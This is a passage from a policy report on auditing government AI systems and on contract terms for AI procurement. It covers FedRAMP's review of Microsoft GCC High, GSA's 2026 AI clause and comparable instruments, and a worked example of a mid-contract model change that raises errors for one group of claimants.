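The agency hired Deloitte, and the firm's findings were still harsh. An assessor faces different pressure when the company being assessed pays for the work and wants to pass.

The US government checks the security of cloud services through FedRAMP, which relies partly on outside firms that the vendors hire. ProPublica investigated how Microsoft's GCC High, a set of online services for sensitive government data, passed this review. In 2020, FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams showing where the product encrypts data as it moves between servers. They spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions, but never received diagrams with the detail they wanted. Microsoft says that it provided comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no clear standard for the diagrams.

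Coalfire and Kratos, two firms Microsoft had hired, told FedRAMP privately that they could not get the information they needed for a proper assessment, according to a former reviewer. FedRAMP had encouraged such private warnings because it knew that assessors might be unwilling to criticise a client in an official report. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and stands by its recommendation. The agency that houses FedRAMP says that having companies pay their own assessors creates no inherent conflict for professional auditors.

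That defence is hard to reconcile with the private channel. FedRAMP would not have needed one if assessors had felt free to put everything in their reports.

The timing of the review did at least as much damage as payment. Agencies were allowed to use GCC High while the review continued, and it spread through the government and the defence industry. In late 2024 a new team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP approved the product anyway, largely because refusing would have disrupted the agencies that already depended on it.

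*The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) draws lessons from this history for agencies now adopting AI. The parallel is close, since cheap introductory deals can make a chatbot part of everyone's work before its assessment begins. Buyers are better placed in one respect, because an agency can test a chatbot's answers without the vendor's help, whereas only Microsoft could draw the missing diagrams.

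Governments can reduce the influence of payment on an assessor's findings by having vendors pay into a common fund and having a public body appoint the assessor and pay it from that fund. The assessor should also have to list in its published report everything it asked for and did not receive. Using public auditors avoids the payment problem, but they have few AI specialists and can examine only a handful of systems a year.

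### Auditors who use AI themselves

Auditors have good reasons to use generative AI. Graham (2026) reports in *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* that the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs uses Microsoft's Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts, documents and questionnaire responses from inspections of health facilities. Using a tool to process every transcript may help auditors spot a complaint that appears in nine hospitals, even if each human inspector would have seen it only once.

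An audit may miss failures if the auditor's tools have the same weaknesses as the system being audited. For example, if a language model leaves medical evidence out of its summaries of claimants' files, an auditor who uses a similar model to check those summaries against the files may miss the same omissions. Some audit firms also don't know how well their own tools work. According to Paoli, Britain's accountancy regulator warned in June 2025 that the biggest firms were failing to monitor how AI affected the quality of their audits.

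A ban would lose a real benefit. An auditor can instead disclose which tasks the software did, have a person open every source that supports a finding, and manually check a random sample of the files in which the software found nothing. The last step is the most likely to reveal omissions.

### The minimum for preventing harm

Most of the audits described here identified failures only after people had lost money or trusted bad advice. To prevent harm, an audit has to come before launch, while the agency can still refuse the system at little cost. Another should follow any change to the law, the model or the task. After Australia changed its penalty rules in 2022, for example, the government went on cancelling payments unlawfully for more than two years.

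The auditor needs access to the working system, including its instructions, logs and test results, and enough real cases to try it on. Interviews and policy documents are a poor substitute. Deloitte's reviewers examined the system and found that the software had no step for an official to make a decision.

An audit has to apply legal and technical criteria together. For the jobseekers' system, a lawyer could have listed each section that requires an official to decide something, and a programmer could have looked for the point in the software where the official does so. If there was no such point, that would have been enough reason to halt the launch. For a chatbot, an audit can combine the two kinds of criteria by marking the chatbot's answers against answers drawn from the statute.

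The agency should publish the report along with its own response, removing only what would help someone attack the system or identify a claimant. It should also be required to act on the findings. One workable rule would bar the agency from launching a system while a finding of illegality or serious harm is unresolved. If the system is already in use, the agency would have 30 days to fix the fault, suspend the system or explain publicly why it will do neither. The rule should also require someone to check every day that a suspended function has stopped, because 45 cancellations followed Australia's pause.

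### Cost, delay and box-ticking

Auditing every system this thoroughly would be wasteful. If an audit costs €50,000, examining all 433 Dutch systems would cost about €21.7 million, whereas examining the 30 that agencies rated as high-risk would cost €1.5 million. To discourage agencies from rating their systems too low, an outside body could re-rate 20 of the others at random each year. Reading a system's description and questioning its owner might take a day.

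Delay does more harm when the new tool would be better than the existing service. Agencies used Microsoft's product throughout the slow FedRAMP review, so the review didn't protect them. A short audit with a fixed deadline, before anyone depended on the product, would have served both Microsoft and the government better. If a vendor hasn't supplied essential information by the deadline, reviewers should reject the application, and the vendor can reapply with the missing information.

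Box-ticking is harder to prevent. Agencies will give stock answers on any form they must complete, and staff may feel after a week on one that they have dealt with the risk. The Dutch police, by contrast, skipped a legally required assessment but still controlled many of the privacy risks, because a prosecutor had to approve each profile. An auditor who looked only for the assessment would have judged the police too harshly. If the police had produced a well-written one, the auditor might never have asked what happened to the drivers.

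A quick way to judge an assessment process is to ask the agency which project it last changed or abandoned because of an assessment. If an agency has assessed fifty systems and changed none of them, either it was unusually careful about what it proposed or it treated the assessments as a formality.

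## Contract terms on changes, access, suspension and exit

A system can pass an audit and become unsuitable within months, most often because the vendor changes the product. The law may also change, as it did for Australian jobseekers in 2022, or staff may start using the system for tasks nobody tested. For example, an office that bought a tool to summarise claimants' files might start asking it which claimants seem dishonest.

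A vendor may have little choice about changing models, because developers retire old ones and products built on them must then move to others. tianpan.co's *The LLM Contract Clauses That Actually Matter* (2026) describes such a move as an emergency for engineers, who have to rerun their tests and rewrite prompts that now produce different results. Many developers sell a model under a dated name, which stays fixed until they retire it, and also under a general name that always leads to the newest version. If a contract gives only the general name, the agency may suddenly get a different model.

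The agency needs contract terms that let it find out whether a new version of the model is suitable and stop using that version if it is not. Refusing all updates would not work for long, and newer models are usually better.

| Term | What it should settle | Wording that gives little protection |
|---|---|---|
| Approved uses | Which tasks the system may do, with a new test before any other | "Public-sector use" |
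| Notice of change | How many days before a change the vendor warns the agency, and for which changes | "Commercially reasonable efforts to inform you" |
| Retesting | A period with both versions available, and a right to refuse the new one | "Customer may evaluate the service" |
| Access to logs | The prompt, sources, output and model version for each case | "Available on request" |
| Audit rights | Who may examine the working system, with the vendor's help | A right to see a certificate |
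| Incident reporting | Which faults the vendor must report and how fast, including faults found by other customers | A duty to report only security breaches |
| Suspension | A right to stop at once, with no fees while the system is off | A right to stop after 30 days if the vendor has not fixed the fault |
| Liability | Who pays to recheck cases and put them right | A cap equal to one year's fees |
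| Exit | Export of records, help with moving, and access to logs while appeals are open | Deletion of all data when the contract ends |

A model contract addendum in Business Law Today (2024) defines the AI system as the contractor's own technology, including updates. A drafting note suggests adding third-party systems to that definition. Without them, the terms might not cover the language model inside the product, which is the part most likely to change.

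### The American clause of autumn 2026

The US General Services Administration (GSA) now has a standard clause on most of these subjects. It announced the final text on 28 September 2026, according to the law blog Inside Government Contracts, and the clause took effect on 19 October. GSA issued it as a class deviation, an authorised departure from its purchasing regulation for a whole category of contracts. GSA's buyers must follow a deviation instead of the text it alters, according to a July version of the memo that GSA (2026) later used to issue the clause.

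*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause stays in force until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation, which requires public comment. Officials can choose whether to add it to existing contracts, so some older chatbots may remain without it. GSA also planned to add the clause in November to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of contracts that federal agencies can order from, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

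GSA's March draft applied to almost any AI that a contractor supplied or used. The June draft covered only language models that process government data and exempted those built into common products such as word processors, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The final clause expressly covers document and productivity tools if the language model is a material feature. This is an important improvement because AI often comes built into office software.

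The clause generally does not apply when a contractor uses AI only inside its own business. A clause like this probably would not have covered Deloitte's report on Australia's jobseeker penalties, which contained invented references.

#### Notice and testing

A contractor has seven calendar days to tell the government about a material change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards, makes the output less truthful, or worsens the product's performance. The contractor judges whether a change has any of these effects, usually without having seen the agency's cases. A contractor whose own tests show an improvement may honestly conclude that it has nothing to report.

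*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends the clause to private buyers because it combines notice of a model change with access to the new model and a right to test it. This combination is much more useful than notice alone, because an agency told only that a model will be withdrawn in 60 days knows when it has to switch, but not whether its claimants will get worse answers after the switch.

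The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses. It should keep the test questions secret beforehand so that vendors cannot tune their products to pass. But after a failed test, the vendor needs to see some of the wrong answers to fix them.

#### Suspension, accuracy and money

The power to suspend is broader in the final text than in either draft. Under the March draft, the government could suspend a system for "performance issues". Under the June draft, it could do so until the vendor had satisfactorily resolved them. Under the final text, it can suspend use "at any time". An agency that suspects its chatbot is giving out wrong appeal deadlines can therefore switch it off before the agency and the vendor agree on the cause.

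The accuracy term became weaker. The contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to prioritise accuracy and indicate uncertainty. This term covers how the contractor works, so a wrong answer is not in itself a breach. If a contractor tested its product sensibly and the product still misstated the income limit in one in every 50 letters, the agency would struggle to prove a breach. A warranty that no more than one in every 200 letters will misstate the limit would be easier to enforce, although GSA could hardly set one figure to suit every product the clause covers.

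The contractor may also have to help pay for decommissioning, or removing the product, if the government ends the contract because of the contractor's failure. The March draft required a contractor that failed to comply with a set of "Unbiased AI Principles" to pay reasonable decommissioning costs, according to JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts*.

The final clause caps the contractor's share of these costs at 25 per cent of the affected order. If a $2 million product costs $800,000 to remove, the contractor pays at most $500,000 and the public pays the rest. For an order priced at 47 cents, like Google's introductory offer, the cap would be about 12 cents.

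Finally, the clause overrides any conflicting terms of service, including those that staff accept with a click. This may be its most useful feature for an ordinary agency, because orders from the GSA catalogue normally include the vendor's standard terms, according to Wiley's earlier alert, *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). But the vendor's terms can still apply to matters the clause doesn't cover.

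### Objections from vendors and from critics

GSA received more than 75 comments on its revised AI clause over the summer. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that vendors' main complaint was about responsibility for other companies' models. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs models from several developers, called it "irrational" to hold a platform company to the rule's standards for models it doesn't control, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia had the opposite concern, that the duties would fall on developers who publish a model for anyone to download and never see government data.

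GSA largely accepted Nvidia's point, and a subcontractor now has duties under the clause only if it handles government data. The main contractor is still responsible for carrying out the clause and must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors.

Palantir's argument works against having to guarantee how someone else trained a model, but it is much weaker against having to test the finished product, report faults and switch models if necessary. The platform company chose which models to offer and can do all three, while the agency often can't.

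Smaller firms have a different worry, the burden of compliance. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, asked for phased deadlines and warned that this burden could fall disproportionately on some firms (PSC, 2026). Some companies also suggested they might sell to the government through channels other than GSA. If many did, agencies would get the same products without the clause.

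Public-interest groups objected mainly to politics in the accuracy rules. A 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles", and the June draft prohibited vendors from building in "partisan or ideological judgments". GSA removed that prohibition and most mentions of the principles. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah" in Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*.

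The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what that phrase meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version had less potential for political misuse, though an official could still use it to pressure a vendor.

Their concern also applies to the suspension power. An official who can suspend a chatbot without proving a fault could suspend a good one because a minister dislikes its answers. Publishing a short reason within a few days of each suspension would discourage this without delaying urgent suspensions.

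### What a harmed person gets

A claimant who loses money because of a wrong output gets no payment, explanation or new decision from the clause, because it governs dealings between the government and its contractor and she is not a party to the contract. She benefits only indirectly, if the agency tests the product, finds the fault and suspends the product in time.

She would probably fail if she tried to enforce the contract herself. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the US Supreme Court refused to let public health facilities sue drug companies for overcharging them in breach of pricing agreements with the federal government, even though the agreements were meant to give the facilities lower prices. English law is more flexible because a contract can expressly give an outsider the right to enforce one of its terms, but vendors' lawyers routinely exclude that right.

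A claimant must therefore seek a remedy from the agency. The contract can still help her if it requires the vendor to hand over her case records and help find everyone else affected by the same fault.

### Other governments' instruments

The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-22, from April 2025, instructs federal agencies buying AI to protect themselves against vendor lock-in, keep the ability to monitor and test what they buy, and require notice before a vendor adds new AI features. The law firm Bradley (2026) sees GSA's clause as a sign of where other agencies are heading under the memo. But these protections bind a vendor only once an official writes them into its contract.

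The EU's voluntary model contractual clauses have a full version for high-risk AI systems and a lighter one for other AI. A group of public buyers and experts updated them in 2025 to match the AI Act. The full version covers data quality, logs, human oversight, accuracy and audits. It also requires the supplier to help the agency explain an individual result to the person affected, which makes it the most useful of these instruments to a claimant. The drafters deliberately left out liability, payment and acceptance, so the agency has to settle those in the main contract.

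Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model clauses for agencies buying AI systems and for contractors who use AI in their work. The clauses for contractors require them to get the buying agency's approval before using AI and to keep records. If Deloitte's contract had included these requirements and the firm had followed them, the department would have learned about the AI-generated references before a journalist asked about them.

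Britain relies mainly on advice. The government's guidelines for AI procurement recommend planning for testing, maintenance and lock-in from the start, but they don't supply a standard clause on model changes. The Procurement Act 2023 generally requires buyers to set and publish at least three performance indicators for contracts worth more than £5 million. The 521 AI contracts that UK public bodies awarded in 2025 averaged about £2.2 million, so many probably fall below that threshold.

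| Instrument | Legal force | Changes and testing | Stopping the system | Paying for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSA clause | Binding once in a contract | Seven-day notice of material worsening; government tests | At any time | Decommissioning costs only, up to 25% of the order |
| M-25-22 | Binds federal agencies | Notice before new AI features; continued monitoring | Agency sets criteria for ending use | Left to the contract |
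| EU model clauses | Voluntary | Updated documents after a substantial modification; audits | Supplier must correct a system that breaches the requirements | Left to the main contract |
| Australian model clauses | Optional until in a contract | Approval of a contractor's own AI use; testing of purchased systems | Depends largely on the main contract | Left to the main contract |
| UK guidance | Advice | Testing throughout the system's life | Left to the contract | Left to the contract |

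### When the model changes mid-contract

Suppose a state benefits agency pays $200,000 a year for an assistant that reads payslips and proposes an income figure for each week. An official confirms every figure. In March the vendor replaces the underlying model. The new one is better at reading ordinary payslips, but when a part-time worker's payslip for a week is missing, it tends to fill the gap with an average. These are the errors that remain after the official's check:

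| | Claims a month | Wrong with the old model | Wrong with the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time workers | 2,000 | 40 (2%) | 160 (8%) |
| Everyone else | 18,000 | 360 (2%) | 180 (1%) |
| All claimants | 20,000 | 400 (2%) | 340 (1.7%) |

The vendor sees that errors have fallen overall. Under a term like GSA's, it could decide in good faith that performance had not worsened and send no notice. The agency could argue that an increase in errors for one group is a form of bias, but only after the harm had occurred. Under the EU clauses, the outcome would depend largely on whether a new model counts as a substantial modification. The agency can avoid both disputes by requiring 30 days' notice of every change of model version, including improvements.

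With such notice and access to both versions, the agency could retest in April before switching. A random sample of 400 past claims would probably mislead it, because only about 40 would come from part-time workers. The agency should expect about eight errors in that sample from the old model and seven from the new one. In a separate sample of 200 part-time workers' claims, it should expect about four errors from the old model and 16 from the new one. None of the five instruments specifies which cases to test, so a legal right to test is useful only if the agency knows which groups to check.

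The best response to that retest would be to accept the new model for most people and keep the old one for part-time workers, which would reduce errors to about 220 a month. If the developer is about to retire the old model, staff would have to handle the part-time workers' 2,000 claims themselves.

Now suppose the agency gets no notice and finds the fault only after three months, when an official notices several successful appeals from shop workers. Under GSA's clause, it could suspend the assistant for all part-time workers that day. Under the other instruments, it would need a suspension term in its main contract. Without one, it might have to give the vendor time to fix the fault while the errors continued. The agency would also need staff to process claims during the suspension. At 15 minutes each, 2,000 claims a month would take 500 hours, the work of about four officials. If the agency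 had dismissed those officials when it introduced the assistant, it could hardly use its right to suspend.

The agency then needs to correct past cases. Using logs that record the model version, it can identify the 6,000 claims from part-time workers that the new model handled. Rechecking them takes 1,500 hours, or $60,000 at $40 an hour, and should find about 480 errors. If half of the people affected were underpaid by an average of $300, the agency owes them $72,000. It has also overpaid the other 240 people by a total of $72,000, which it should write off if the law allows, because they reported their income honestly. Benefits law requires the agency to pay people correctly, while the procurement instruments can at most make the vendor supply the records.

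The agency would have owed the underpaid claimants their $72,000 anyway. Its losses total $132,000, made up of $60,000 for rechecking and $72,000 in overpayments. The vendor will argue that the old model would have made 120 of the 480 errors, that an official approved every figure, and that it made reasonable efforts. If the agency ended the contract for cause, it could recover at most $50,000 under GSA's clause, and only for removing the product. Under the EU clauses, its recovery would depend on the liability terms in its main contract.

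A narrower promise would probably work better than a broad claim for damages. The contract could make the vendor pay $10 for each case the agency has to recheck because of an unannounced model change. In this example, that would cover the full $60,000. Both sides can easily check whether the vendor sent a notice and how many cases the new version handled, so neither has to prove carelessness. Vendors may also accept a known price more readily than an open-ended liability.

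### Why buyers often get weaker terms

Most agencies start from the vendor's contract. Under standard terms for generative AI, vendors commonly don't promise accurate output and limit their liability to roughly what the customer paid over the previous year. With such a cap, the agency in the example could recover at most $200,000, and only if it could prove a breach. The cap would be 47 cents for an agency on a 47-cent offer, so a nominal price removes most of the vendor's financial reason to prevent errors.

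The same terms often give the customer ownership of the model's output. In terms on the website of Carahsoft, a reseller to US governments, OpenAI assigns its rights in the output to the customer. Ownership helps an agency publish a report or keep records, but the agency still has to deal with the error if a letter gives the wrong appeal deadline.

Resellers and cloud companies lengthen the supply chain. An agency might sign with a reseller for a product that an integrator built on a model available through Amazon. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* includes terms under which Anthropic is not responsible for third-party features that customers use with its models. That is reasonable for Anthropic, but if the integrator and the reseller have similar exclusions, the agency may find that no company has promised that the whole product works. The agency should insist that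 the company it pays accept responsibility for the whole product, and let that company negotiate with its own suppliers.

Even strong government contract terms may be open to negotiation. GSA's March draft allowed the two sides to revise some provisions by agreement, and Bradley advised contractors to arrive with a clear analysis of the changes they wanted. A large vendor has lawyers who can prepare that analysis for every contract, while a small city may have one official who handles all its purchasing.

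Lock-in weakens the buyer further over time. After two years, staff have adapted their work to the product, and the vendor holds the prompts, the logs and the record of past corrections. Terms.Law, a legal podcast, recommends a right to export all of this in a usable format, even after suspension or termination. A benefits agency needs that continued access because appeals may go on long after the vendor has gone. The agency should test an export during the pilot, while it can still back out if the files are unreadable.

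An agency can avoid forced updates by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The agency or its host can then keep the exact version that passed the test for as long as it likes. More than 230 companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, argued in a July letter that open models protect users from dependence on a single provider. The agency still needs someone to run the model and fix security faults, which a small office may find harder than switching vendors.

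An agency that can't change the contract terms still controls what it uses the product for. It can keep a chatbot away from questions about appeals, pay month by month, save a copy of every output in its own system and retest the product monthly. These steps won't make the vendor pay for anything, but they limit how many people a bad update can affect.

### Buying together

Agencies that buy together can demand terms that none of them could get alone. GSA could override vendors' standard conditions because it buys for the whole federal government. Joint buying doesn't have to exclude small vendors. In October 2026 GSA signed its first direct OneGov contract with a small business, a Maryland firm that will discount licences and pilots until 30 September 2028 (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*).

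Cities and counties could do the same. A county that spends $20,000 a year is a minor customer, but fifty of them could issue a joint tender for $1 million a year, which would interest most vendors. They could also share one lawyer and start from the template vendor agreement that the GovAI Coalition already publishes.

A central office may negotiate hard over price and data security but omit the terms that protect claimants, leaving every member without them. A faulty update may also reach all fifty counties on the same morning.

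The joint contract should therefore guarantee every county notice, logs and exit rights, and let each county suspend the product on its own. A county with many seasonal farm workers may need to stop using a version that works well elsewhere. That county's retest results should go to the other 49 counties on the same day, since some of them will have farm workers too.
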